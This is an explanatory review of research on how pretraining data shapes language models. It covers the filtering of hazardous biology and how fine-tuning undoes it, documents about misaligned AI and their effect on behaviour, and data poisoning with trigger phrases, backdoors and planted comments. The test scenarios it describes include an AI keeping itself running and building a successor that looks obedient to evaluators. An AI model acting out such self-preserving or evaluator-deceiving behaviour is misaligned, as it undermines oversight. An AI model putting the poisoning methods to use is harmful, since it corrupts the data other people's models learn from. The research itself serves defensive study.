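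The studies did different amounts of retraining, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether filtering lasts. Judging by its size and the computation used, the largest protein model needed roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens to recover. That is about three to four times as many as *Deep Ignorance* gave its language models, which might also have recovered with more training.

The two results are close in dollar terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars, and they treat this as the cost of undoing the filter. But the filtered models had still not caught up after that run, so 50 dollars is better read as a lower bound. Filtering is much more durable than the post-training methods it was compared with, but in both studies the computing needed to undo most or all of it was cheap.

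Finding suitable data may cost far more. Most protein sequences are in public databases, already sorted by family, and Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of collecting them out of their estimate. For text, someone has to find the right documents and recognise which ones are accurate. *Deep Ignorance* notes that producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than WMDP, which is a harmless substitute for it. A filter might therefore stop someone who has computing power but lacks the data or the expertise to choose it, though it would do little to stop someone who already has suitable data.

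The kind of knowledge may matter as well. Proteins in a family resemble one another, so training on some of them helps a model predict the rest. Facts in a biology exam are less related to one another, and a model may have to read each one somewhere. The protein study offers some support for this. Fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap between its score on viral mutations and that of the original unfiltered model, without using any of the removed data. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind.

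Recovery costs more for larger models, rising from about $15 at 650 million parameters to up to $79 at 3 billion. Larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning, but the filter had also left them further behind. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle to recovery in much larger models. Even so, restoring the 3-billion-parameter model took at most about 0.4% of the computation used to train it.

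This is hard to extrapolate from. Larger protein models needed a larger share of the original training tokens to recover, which Maiwald and colleagues say contradicts a finding in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They also trained only one model per combination of size and filter, and stopped well before the 500,000 steps used for the original models of this design. The filter's effect was still growing when they stopped, so fully trained models might lose more and take longer to recover. Chen and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning on Anthropic's models.

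*Deep Ignorance* also tested a way to make relearning harder. The researchers had a language model rewrite the removed papers with false information and added the results to midtraining, hoping the model in training would learn wrong answers. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it raised scores on several tests of the removed biology. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the model enough of the subject's vocabulary to help it guess.

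*DETER* (2026) instead adds suppression to pre-training, so that some training steps make the model worse at predicting medical text. Suppression made medical knowledge harder to restore even when the corpus still contained medical documents, but ordinary training on those documents worked against it. Filtering them out reduced this conflict and gave a better trade-off between resistance and general ability. The largest model tested had about a billion parameters and medicine was again only a stand-in, so it is too early to say whether the method would protect a large model against a determined attacker.

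### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still read and reason about text on the removed subject. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 new questions, written from the abstracts of biology papers with the help of a language model. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A search tool could therefore supply much of what the filter removed, although a person with that tool could also read the material directly.

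Circuit breaking was more useful here. Models trained with it often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer, and combining it with filtering protected against a wider range of attacks than either method did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

A filtered model's ability to use supplied text could even help a developer who keeps the weights private. *Deep Ignorance* suggests giving trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, a version connected to a database of sensitive material, while everyone else uses the same model without the database.

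## Stories about misbehaving AI, and when in training the clean data comes

A model that has never read the biology papers doesn't know the biology. Text about AI may matter for a different reason. Developers ask the finished model to act as an AI assistant, and by then it has read a great deal about how AIs act, including novels about murderous computers and research on how AI systems might deceive people. If it predicts what an AI would do from such text, it may behave badly because its data describes AIs behaving badly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this self-fulfilling misalignment. (An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users don't want.)

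### Four models that read different things about AI

Tice and colleagues compared four models with the same size and basic training setup as those in *Deep Ignorance* (6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens).

The first model was the unfiltered model from that study with a new midtraining stage, and it was trained on all the data. For the second, filtering with a word list removed 9.30% of the pre-training data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which were replaced with repeats of the remaining documents. The third was trained on the unfiltered data plus 5.5 billion tokens of machine-written documents about misaligned AIs, about 1% of the total. The fourth was trained on the unfiltered data plus the same amount of machine-written text about well-behaved AIs.

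The word list removed any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any document that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". It therefore also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, including a report on a public hearing about the ethics of military AI.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on published texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own values, while making it look obedient to evaluators in the second case. The misaligned action is always one that would help an AI achieve many different possible aims, for instance by keeping it running or gaining it resources.

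Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the added documents were written to match them. For each of these, about 2,800 documents showed an AI in a similar situation choosing the good action, and about as many showed it choosing the bad one. The documents included news reports, research papers and film summaries. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

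All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO on about 270,000 pairs of answers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Articles, base model | Textbook, base model | Articles, after post-training | Articles, after post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
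|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Misaligned AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.3 |

Filtering lowered the base model's rate on the article questions by 14 points. Adding good examples without removing any bad ones lowered it by 36 points. After post-training, the filtered model was only 4 points better than the unfiltered one, while the model with good examples was 22 points better.

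### Why adding did more than removing

An ideal predictor's output depends on the proportion of bad examples in similar contexts, not their total number in the corpus. If a corpus contains 100 passages in which an AI faces a certain choice, and the AI misbehaves in 45 of them, the predictor assigns misbehaviour a probability of 45%. Removing 90% of the passages about AI, good and bad alike, leaves that probability unchanged. Adding 2,815 passages in which the AI behaves well to the original 100 lowers it to about 1.5%.

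A filter that removed only the bad passages would do even better, but a word list can't separate them from the good ones. If it removes nearly everything about AI, the model has to rely on other text, such as stories about people who face similar choices. Tice and colleagues found some sign of this in personality tests. The filtered base model scored closer to chance than the others, which they attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

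In many of the good documents, the AI considers the misaligned action, explains its appeal and rejects it. The researchers also tried public-domain fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kindly AI. It had far less effect than the targeted documents, despite having more tokens. Matching the documents to the test situations seems to have mattered more than portraying AI favourably in general.

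Counting examples doesn't explain the third model, though. Adding 2,780 bad passages to the original 100 would put the predicted rate of misbehaviour at about 98%, but the model chose the misaligned action on only 51% of the article questions. On the textbook questions, the bad documents had no effect. Perhaps the rest of the corpus, with its many examples of people condemning lies and betrayal, counteracted them. The model's rate also dropped sharply early in midtraining, although the share of bad documents hadn't changed, and the researchers have no explanation for the drop.

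### How far the result reaches

Tice and colleagues trained each model once, and their error estimates cover only different wordings of the questions, so the rise from 45 to 51% could be due to chance differences between training runs. The drop to 9% is much too large for that, and models given the good documents at other stages of training had similarly low rates.

The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models is harder to judge. The unfiltered model was the most likely to favour an answer because of its position. Since the researchers asked every question in both orders, a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%. Some of the unfiltered model's 45% may come from choosing by position rather than content, in which case filtering improved its behaviour by less than 14 points.

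Other post-training can produce similar scores without any special documents. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of about the same size, chose the misaligned action on 15.2% of the article questions, compared with 13.2% for the post-trained model with good examples. OLMo 3 also had different pre-training data, so the comparison is loose. But Tice and colleagues' post-training was a fairly weak test, because its safety examples dealt mainly with toxicity and dangerous requests, not with deception or power-seeking.

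The questions are also easy for a strong model. GPT-5.2 could evidently tell which action was misaligned, and it chose according to its instructions. It picked the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI.

Good examples in the pre-training data didn't protect the models against later harmful fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. All four did, and none of the pre-training corpora consistently helped.

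Answering a multiple-choice question is also different from taking an action. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of the good documents, another on the same number of tokens of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training.

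On the original questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller and the scores were much better overall. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on the good and bad documents behaved similarly on most tests, and on one test the model trained on the bad documents behaved better. When the models worked as agents on tasks where they could cheat or break rules, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

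In the conversation tests, models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as a model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may make AI misbehaviour more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that the effects might last longer if the documents were introduced earlier in pre-training.

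The original experiment gives good evidence that training on text about AI changes how a base model plays the role of an AI in situations like those the text describes. It is much weaker evidence that science fiction makes deployed assistants dangerous. Geodesic Research, which ran the experiment, now writes that leading developers use the technique, but that it is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through production post-training.

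### Does it matter when the good examples come?

A commenter on an early version of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted on a forum for AI safety research, questioned whether the pre-training part mattered. The commenter thought the good documents might work because of their content, and might work just as well if an ordinary pre-trained model were trained on them at the end. The commenter gave a 50% chance that the improvement would last about as long in that case, and suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions.

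The early version addressed the first point by reporting that models drifted back towards the behaviour they had learned before post-training when they were fine-tuned further on unrelated tasks. That would mean good behaviour learned early could return after later training had disturbed it. But the drift disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more data and a somewhat different mixture. They wrote that they "were mostly reading tea leaves" and withdrew the claim.

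The final paper of Tice and colleagues tests the commenter's suggestion almost directly. Some models read the added documents only during midtraining. Others finished ordinary midtraining and then trained on another billion tokens, half of them from the added documents. These are the misalignment rates on the article questions:

| When the documents were added | Added tokens | Bad examples, base model | Bad examples, after post-training | Good examples, base model | Good examples, after post-training |
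|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8 | 26.9 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| During midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2 | 44.6 | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| In a final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 73.5 | 45.7 | 0.9 | 15.2 |

The commenter was largely right about good examples. Adding half a billion tokens of them at the end of training helped the post-trained model almost as much as spreading eleven times as many over the whole of training, and it helped the base model more. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model without paying for a new pre-training run. Adding the examples only during midtraining worked less well, which doesn't fit a simple rule that later is better, but each result comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance.

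The timing of the bad examples seems to have mattered more. When they were spread throughout training, the post-trained model behaved better than the unfiltered one, whose rate was 34.9%. When they were added late, it behaved about 10 points worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target, as in the experiment that added 4chan posts to C4. But the examples were also more concentrated when added late. They made up half of the final billion tokens, compared with about 1% of the text when spread throughout, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of density.

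The commenter's second point has only a partial answer. The good examples also helped on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-choice format, and the OpenAI experiment suggests that the benefit shrinks as the tests become less similar.

### Why the researchers would leave AI discussion in

Tice and colleagues don't recommend removing discussion of AI from training data, even though their filtered model scored better. When they had already added good examples throughout training, filtering reduced the base model's misalignment rate only from 9.2% to 4.2%. After post-training, the filtered version was slightly worse, at 15.6% compared with 13.2%. They judge such gains too small to justify the work of filtering and the loss of useful text.

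In the forum discussion, they added that a model with no knowledge of AI risk would be a poor assistant for safety research and adviser to policymakers and the public. Another participant argued that such a model would also lack the context to judge its own conduct. If training accidentally rewards exploiting a flaw in how work is scored, a model that has read about this problem may treat it as a known fault in the training setup, while one that hasn't may draw a worse lesson about what people want from it. The paper doesn't test this argument.

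The researchers make an exception for some kinds of text, which they think may be worth removing. For example, a detailed account of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching.

### Starting safety measures at different points

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* studies timing more systematically, with models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. Instead of deleting harmful documents, the researchers put them to use in three ways:

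- They had a language model rewrite harmful documents to keep the useful information and explain the danger.
- They turned the most harmful ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request.
- In some runs, they also scattered a warning marker through harmful text, so that the model learned to predict the marker where the text was unsafe.

Three models trained on safe text only until they began receiving this material, 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through training. A fourth, labelled 100%, trained on safe text to the end. All the models then went through the same instruction training, which included refusals. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

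With ordinary text generation, the safest base models started at 20 or 60%. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and its cleaner data gave it no advantage after instruction training. After the mathematics fine-tuning, starting at about 20% worked best. Filtering alone therefore did worse than training on text that explained harmful subjects or demonstrated a refusal, which agrees with the results on AI stories. The safe-only model's pre-training also lacked the refusals included in the others', so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harmful content.

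Using the warning marker during generation changed the best start point. The method keeps ten possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. This worked best when the model had seen the marker from the beginning of training, probably because it had more time to learn which text the marker belonged to. Simple classifiers also separated safe from unsafe text most easily in the activations of models with early start points. But those models weren't the safest with ordinary generation, so a clear internal distinction between safe and unsafe text doesn't guarantee safe output.

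The researchers also ran an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. With the marker-based method, models that started at 20 or 60% resisted this attack much better than those that started at 0 or 100%. With ordinary generation, the start point made no noticeable difference.

Starting later did not clearly improve general ability. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2% for the earliest start, 36.7% for the 20% start, 35.6% for the 60% start and 36.1% for safe text alone. Models with an early start also refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

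The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language and the world. An earlier start also means more safety material in total: 600 billion tokens of the mixed corpus when training begins with it, compared with 240 billion for the 60% start. The safest models weren't the ones that had seen the most of it, so quantity alone can't explain the results. But the repeated measurements came from sampling the same models several times rather than repeating the pre-training, so the difference between the 20% and 60% starts may partly reflect chance.

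### Raw text first and clean text last

Most developers pre-train on fairly raw text and midtrain on cleaner text, which matches none of these schedules. The timing study began with safe text, so it offers only indirect guidance here, but it suggests that a developer can wait to add the safety material until training is well under way.

Clean text is more useful at the end of training than at the beginning, because late training often has an outsized effect, as it did in the pronoun experiment by Biderman and colleagues. In the AI experiment, documents added in the final billion tokens changed the base models most, although those tokens were less than 0.2% of the total. In the forum discussion, Tice and colleagues also mentioned preliminary results from a model pre-trained on raw text and midtrained on filtered text with good examples, which behaved much like a model whose data they had filtered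 from the start. The good examples were probably the main influence on both models' behavior.

Clean text corrects a model mainly in the contexts that the text contains. Midtraining on polite prose makes abuse less likely after a neutral prompt, but few pages of the clean corpus begin like a hateful forum thread, so the model gets little training in continuing such a thread differently. Because the network uses the same parameters in all contexts, the training might still change its behavior there, or make it forget part of what it learned. Tice and colleagues found little sign of either in their setting. After post-training, they trained their models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, and the misalignment rates stayed about the same.

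When late data does cover the context, a small amount can outweigh much more earlier text, as Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of the task in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair and cheapest choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheaper crew over the fair one, and the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

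Midtraining thus determined the behaviour that the fine-tuning examples left unspecified, but it lost its influence once a few examples specified that behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of influence in a more favourable setting, where two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had been trained on different documents beforehand.

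Midtraining had a weaker effect on rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the large model on examples of only five of the charter's seven clauses, it followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on documents about the charter. The gain shrank when the midtraining documents described these two clauses without showing an AI applying them. The task was artificial and most results come from single runs, but they suggest that clean documents are most useful when they show the desired behaviour in the situations where it is needed.

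The earlier material also remained in the model after it stopped guiding the model's choices. The model fine-tuned with the 2% of conflicting examples could still recite the charter, and in conversation it claimed to prefer rules over profit about as often as the model that followed the rules.

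## One model trained on wrong and corrected text without labels

A developer who corrects the errors in a corpus could keep the original pages and train one model on both versions. By the mixture formula, an ideal predictor then gives an error and its correction half the probability each, unless other pages make one of them more likely.

Suppose 30 of 100 pages about an illness repeat the same myth. An ideal predictor trained on them would repeat it 30% of the time. Replacing the 30 faulty pages with corrected ones lowers this to zero. Keeping the faulty pages and adding the 30 corrected ones lowers it only to 23% (30 of 130), and adding a cleaned copy of all 100 pages lowers it to 15% (30 of 200). A real network might do better if true statements were easier to learn than false ones.

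### Mathematics problems with two answers

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the corpus twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, and neither was labeled.

In one version of the corpus, a step in each wrong solution contained a random but plausible error, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. A model can learn a false rule the same way it learns a true one, but it can only memorise random errors one by one. Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch, four times at each size.

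Comparing the probability a model gives the correct solution with the probability it gives the wrong solution in the corpus is misleading when errors can take several forms. Suppose there are four possible errors, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.125. The correct solution is then four times as likely as the wrong one in every comparison, even though the model has only copied the frequencies in its data and would still write a wrong solution half the time.

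Krestnikov therefore counted every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written for a problem, 12 on average:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …)

The table shows the percentage of the probability that the model assigns to the correct solution. A model that copies the frequencies in its training text scores 50%, however many forms the errors can take.

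| Parameters | Random errors, all possible errors counted | Random errors, only the error in the corpus counted | Consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 48.8 |

With random errors, the largest model preferred the correct solution by only about 1.4 to 1. Counting a single error would have suggested a preference of more than 3 to 1.

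The smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. Small models also give probability to solutions that appear nowhere in the corpus, so their very low scores don't mean that they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no wrong solutions, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 99.7% of the probability, but the 3.5-million-parameter model gave it only 64.1%. The measure could therefore miss a slight preference in a small model. On another corpus, which didn't pair each problem with both solutions, the preference appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

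When the false rule was consistent, the correct solution got about half the probability at every size. The scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. For problems whose solutions were the same length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

### When wrong versions outnumber right ones

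The preference for correct solutions over random errors persisted when Krestnikov added more errors. With four different wrong solutions for each correct one, a model that copied frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the probability. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%.

When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, models favoured whichever version was more common. The smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. A developer could presumably make a model favour the corrected version of a page by including it several times, but deleting the original would be simpler.

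Whether errors are random or consistent also affects what a model writes. Krestnikov had the models solve test problems by choosing the most probable token at each step. At 86 million parameters, the model trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and the model trained with a false rule solved 35.5%. Random errors do less damage here partly because the model divides probability among different wrong answers. Even if those answers get half the probability in total, the correct answer can still be more probable than any one of them.

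Scanning mistakes and mistyped numbers probably resemble the random errors, while a popular myth is more like the false rule because many pages repeat it in nearly the same form. If so, keeping both the wrong and corrected versions of a page does little harm for typing errors, but leaves a model about as likely to repeat a myth as to correct it.

### Claims that the author withdrew

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models prefer true answers because these are easier to compress. A single rule generates all the correct solutions, but a model has to store each random error separately. Two experiments seemed to support this argument until Krestnikov counted all the possible errors.

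The first experiment chose at random among several false rules for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's win rate from 47 to 79%, but its share of the probability stayed almost the same, at 47.9 and 47.8%. The correct solution won more often because the probability of an error was now split between two rules, so the higher win rate isn't strong evidence that models reject errors they can't predict.

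The second experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a table to the result of a multiplication. The table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries, and larger tables made the rule take more information to describe. If models preferred whatever is shortest to describe, they should have favored the correct solution more as the table grew. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's score against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6 to 71.8%, but its share against all possible errors fell from 55.6 to 51.3%.

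Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that the preference for correct answers exists at every model size and that models favor consistent errors over the truth because the errors are simpler. The paper now presents compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they established.

The table experiment also produced an exception to the main result. When the table has one entry, the false rule is fully consistent, but the correct solution still got more than half the probability at every size. This may be because the rule changed only the first multiplication and left the remaining steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. It therefore isn't clear which consistent errors a model will learn as readily as correct solutions.

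### Errors that a model can learn to predict

A later experiment kept the set of possible errors fixed and varied how easily a model could predict which of them the corpus would contain. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error. Krestnikov tested models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on problems they hadn't seen in training.

| How the corpus chose its wrong answer | Correct answer's share across five model sizes (%) |
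|---|---|
| At random | 54.5 to 56.8 |
| One false rule | 49.3 to 50.7 |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.1 to 44.7 |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 96.4 to 99.0 |

The small advantage of the correct answer thus disappeared when the models could predict the errors, and this held at every size.

The scores below 50% don't show that the models preferred false answers. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the digit pointed to, the correct one got 64 to 72% of the probability. The rest of the shortfall came from other possible errors, so these models may just have been less sure of the right answer. The corpora also contained different problems, which might have made one of them harder to learn from.

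These results come from a single-author preprint, and the main evidence comes only from artificial mathematics. The billion-parameter models trained on less than half of their corpus, and most settings had two runs. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design barely preferred correct text to random errors, scoring 51.2%, so the effect may depend partly on the architecture. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

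### Evidence from ordinary text and larger models

Krestnikov also ran the experiment on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In half of the training text, a fixed scheme replaced names, so "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models favoured the true paragraph in only 46 to 49% of comparisons, consistent with the result for false rules in mathematics. Another version replaced names at random, but each paragraph then had so many possible false forms that the comparison could not measure the model's preference.

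Frequency also matters in models that have already gone through ordinary pre-training. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes experiments that further trained several such models on pairs of competing associations and changed only the relative frequency of the two between runs. The models shifted towards the more frequent association in all nine combinations of model and random starting point. The shift was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in a Llama model.

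A model's apparent preference for truth can also change during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved copies of OLMo 3 from many points in its pre-training. Each copy was given some obviously true and false statements with the right verdicts, then had to judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. As training progressed, the model's verdicts switched repeatedly between matching what is true and matching what sounds true. In another test, on simple sums whose example answers formed a pattern the model could follow instead of calculating, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy went from 81% to zero and back to 82% within 40 billion tokens. Its scores on common benchmarks were stable throughout.

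A single saved model is therefore weak evidence that training on contradictory text has produced a lasting preference for either version. Larger models switched less on easy tasks but still switched on harder ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data influences which one the model uses.

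### A few hundred planted documents

A corpus that contains a myth usually also contains accurate pages on the same subject. Some unwanted text has no such counterpart, and a model may then learn it from very few examples. The best evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants text in the training data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a particular phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 or 500 of these documents, but not with 100, the phrase made models of every size write gibberish. The models still wrote normally without the phrase.

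Larger models trained on proportionally more text, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect was still about as strong. Previous research had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, points out that under this assumption, attacking a large model would require an unrealistic amount of planted text.

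The mixture formula helps explain why the percentage mattered so little. The phrase occurs only in the planted documents, so it identifies the source with certainty: G(text) is zero and w is 1 for any planted share e. Adding ordinary text lowers e but doesn't change what follows the phrase.

The formula doesn't explain why 100 documents were too few, since an ideal predictor could learn the association from one. A real network's parameters change only slightly at each training step, so it has to train on a pattern repeatedly to learn it. Souly and colleagues suggest that it needs a certain number of successive updates on the planted text. They also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

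This result seems to conflict with that of Gu and colleagues, whose small model did not learn invented biographies when they made up less than a certain share of its training data. The reason may be that a single association takes up far less capacity than thousands of biographies.

Training on both the raw and the cleaned corpus would give little protection against the planted documents. If the cleaning deleted them, the combined corpus would still contain the same number of them, at half the original percentage, and the model would probably learn from them just as well. If the cleaning replaced the meaningless text with normal text, the ideal predictor would still write gibberish after the phrase half the time.

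In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a particular phrase. They varied the share of planted documents from 0.1 to 5%, and again the number of planted documents best predicted whether the model learned to switch. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, and how quickly depended on how they had spread the planted documents through training. They didn't test whether the effect survives post-training. Anthropic says it is also unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex and harmful behaviour.

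### How much planted text survives cleaning

These experiments put the planted documents directly into the training data. Text planted on the real web would get there only if a crawler collected it and it passed several filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text posted in public comment sections would get through. They simulated the posts on stored copies of pages and did not post on live websites.

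They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a Common Crawl sample. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages then passed the filters of a recent open corpus. Multiplying the three figures gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

or about 0.13% of all pages. This is an estimate of how many pages could carry such text into a corpus, not of how many do. It may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal. Other developers' filters may also remove more or less.

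The filters removed most of the pages, mainly because of content other than the planted text. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed, and Graf and colleagues conclude that the planted text had no significant effect on whether a page passed. A quality filter scores a whole page, so one misleading comment under a well-written article makes little difference. The researchers suggest that developers extract comments separately and either drop them or filter them on their own.

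Some developers rewrite a corpus with a language model to improve its quality, but this also gave only partial protection. Rewriting removed planted gibberish but left about two thirds of the planted claims meant to influence a model's opinions. A rewriter that preserves a text's meaning will generally preserve fluent false claims too.

### Why a percentage can be the wrong dose

Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing small amounts of planted text that praised one company over a competitor. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring that company than to the same statements with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this rate over a clean model of the same size. The token counts are approximate because they are calculated from the roughly 40 training tokens per parameter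 that each model received.

| Model size | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens | Increase in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 |

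The same 0.001% had almost four times as much effect on the larger model, which was trained on 20 times as many planted tokens. The effect follows the number of planted tokens much more closely than the percentage, and it levels off at around 19 points. Larger models may also learn more from each planted passage, so this comparison doesn't prove that the count alone matters, but it fits the results of Souly and colleagues.

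How often a model repeats a false claim also depends on how many pages contradict it. Suppose 250 pages make the same false claim. If 50 other pages give the correct answer, an ideal predictor repeats the claim 83% of the time. If 100,000 other pages give the correct answer, it repeats the claim 0.25% of the time. In a corpus of ten billion pages, the false pages make up 0.0000025% of the text in both cases, counting by page.

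The percentage of planted pages is therefore a poor guide to whether a filter has made a corpus safe from a specific falsehood. If a filter misses a constant fraction of planted pages, more of them get through as the corpus grows, even though their percentage stays the same. The danger is greatest for obscure subjects, which have few accurate pages to offset the false ones.

Later training can reduce the effect. After Graf and colleagues trained their models on clean conversations, the increase at the highest dose fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. They used only 20 test statements for each of three pairs of companies, so the remaining increase in the largest model could easily be due to chance. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different kind of planted association survived clean post-training and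 grew stronger with model size, while ordinary benchmark scores stayed about the same.

A percentage is a more natural measure of damage to a model's general ability to predict text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with matched clean models. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity followed

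increase ≈ C × eᵃ

where e is the corrupted share of the corpus, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both constants changed with model size and the length of training, so a measurement on a small model doesn't directly give the damage to a large one.

They also prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the exponent a would generally be 2 for a model trained to its optimum. Cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. In their experiments, they measured exponents that were not whole numbers. They suggest this is because rare examples carry much of the useful information in language, and a model that trains long enough to learn from them also becomes more exposed to the corrupted text.

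## One model trained on labelled good and bad text

A developer who wants to keep the faulty pages can label them. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 pages about an illness repeat a myth. If the developer adds a cleaned copy of all 100 without labelling any pages, an ideal predictor trained on the 200 pages repeats the myth 15% of the time. If every page begins with the word "original" or "corrected", the predictor repeats the myth 30% of the time after "original" and never after "corrected". The developer can then put "corrected" in front of every prompt.

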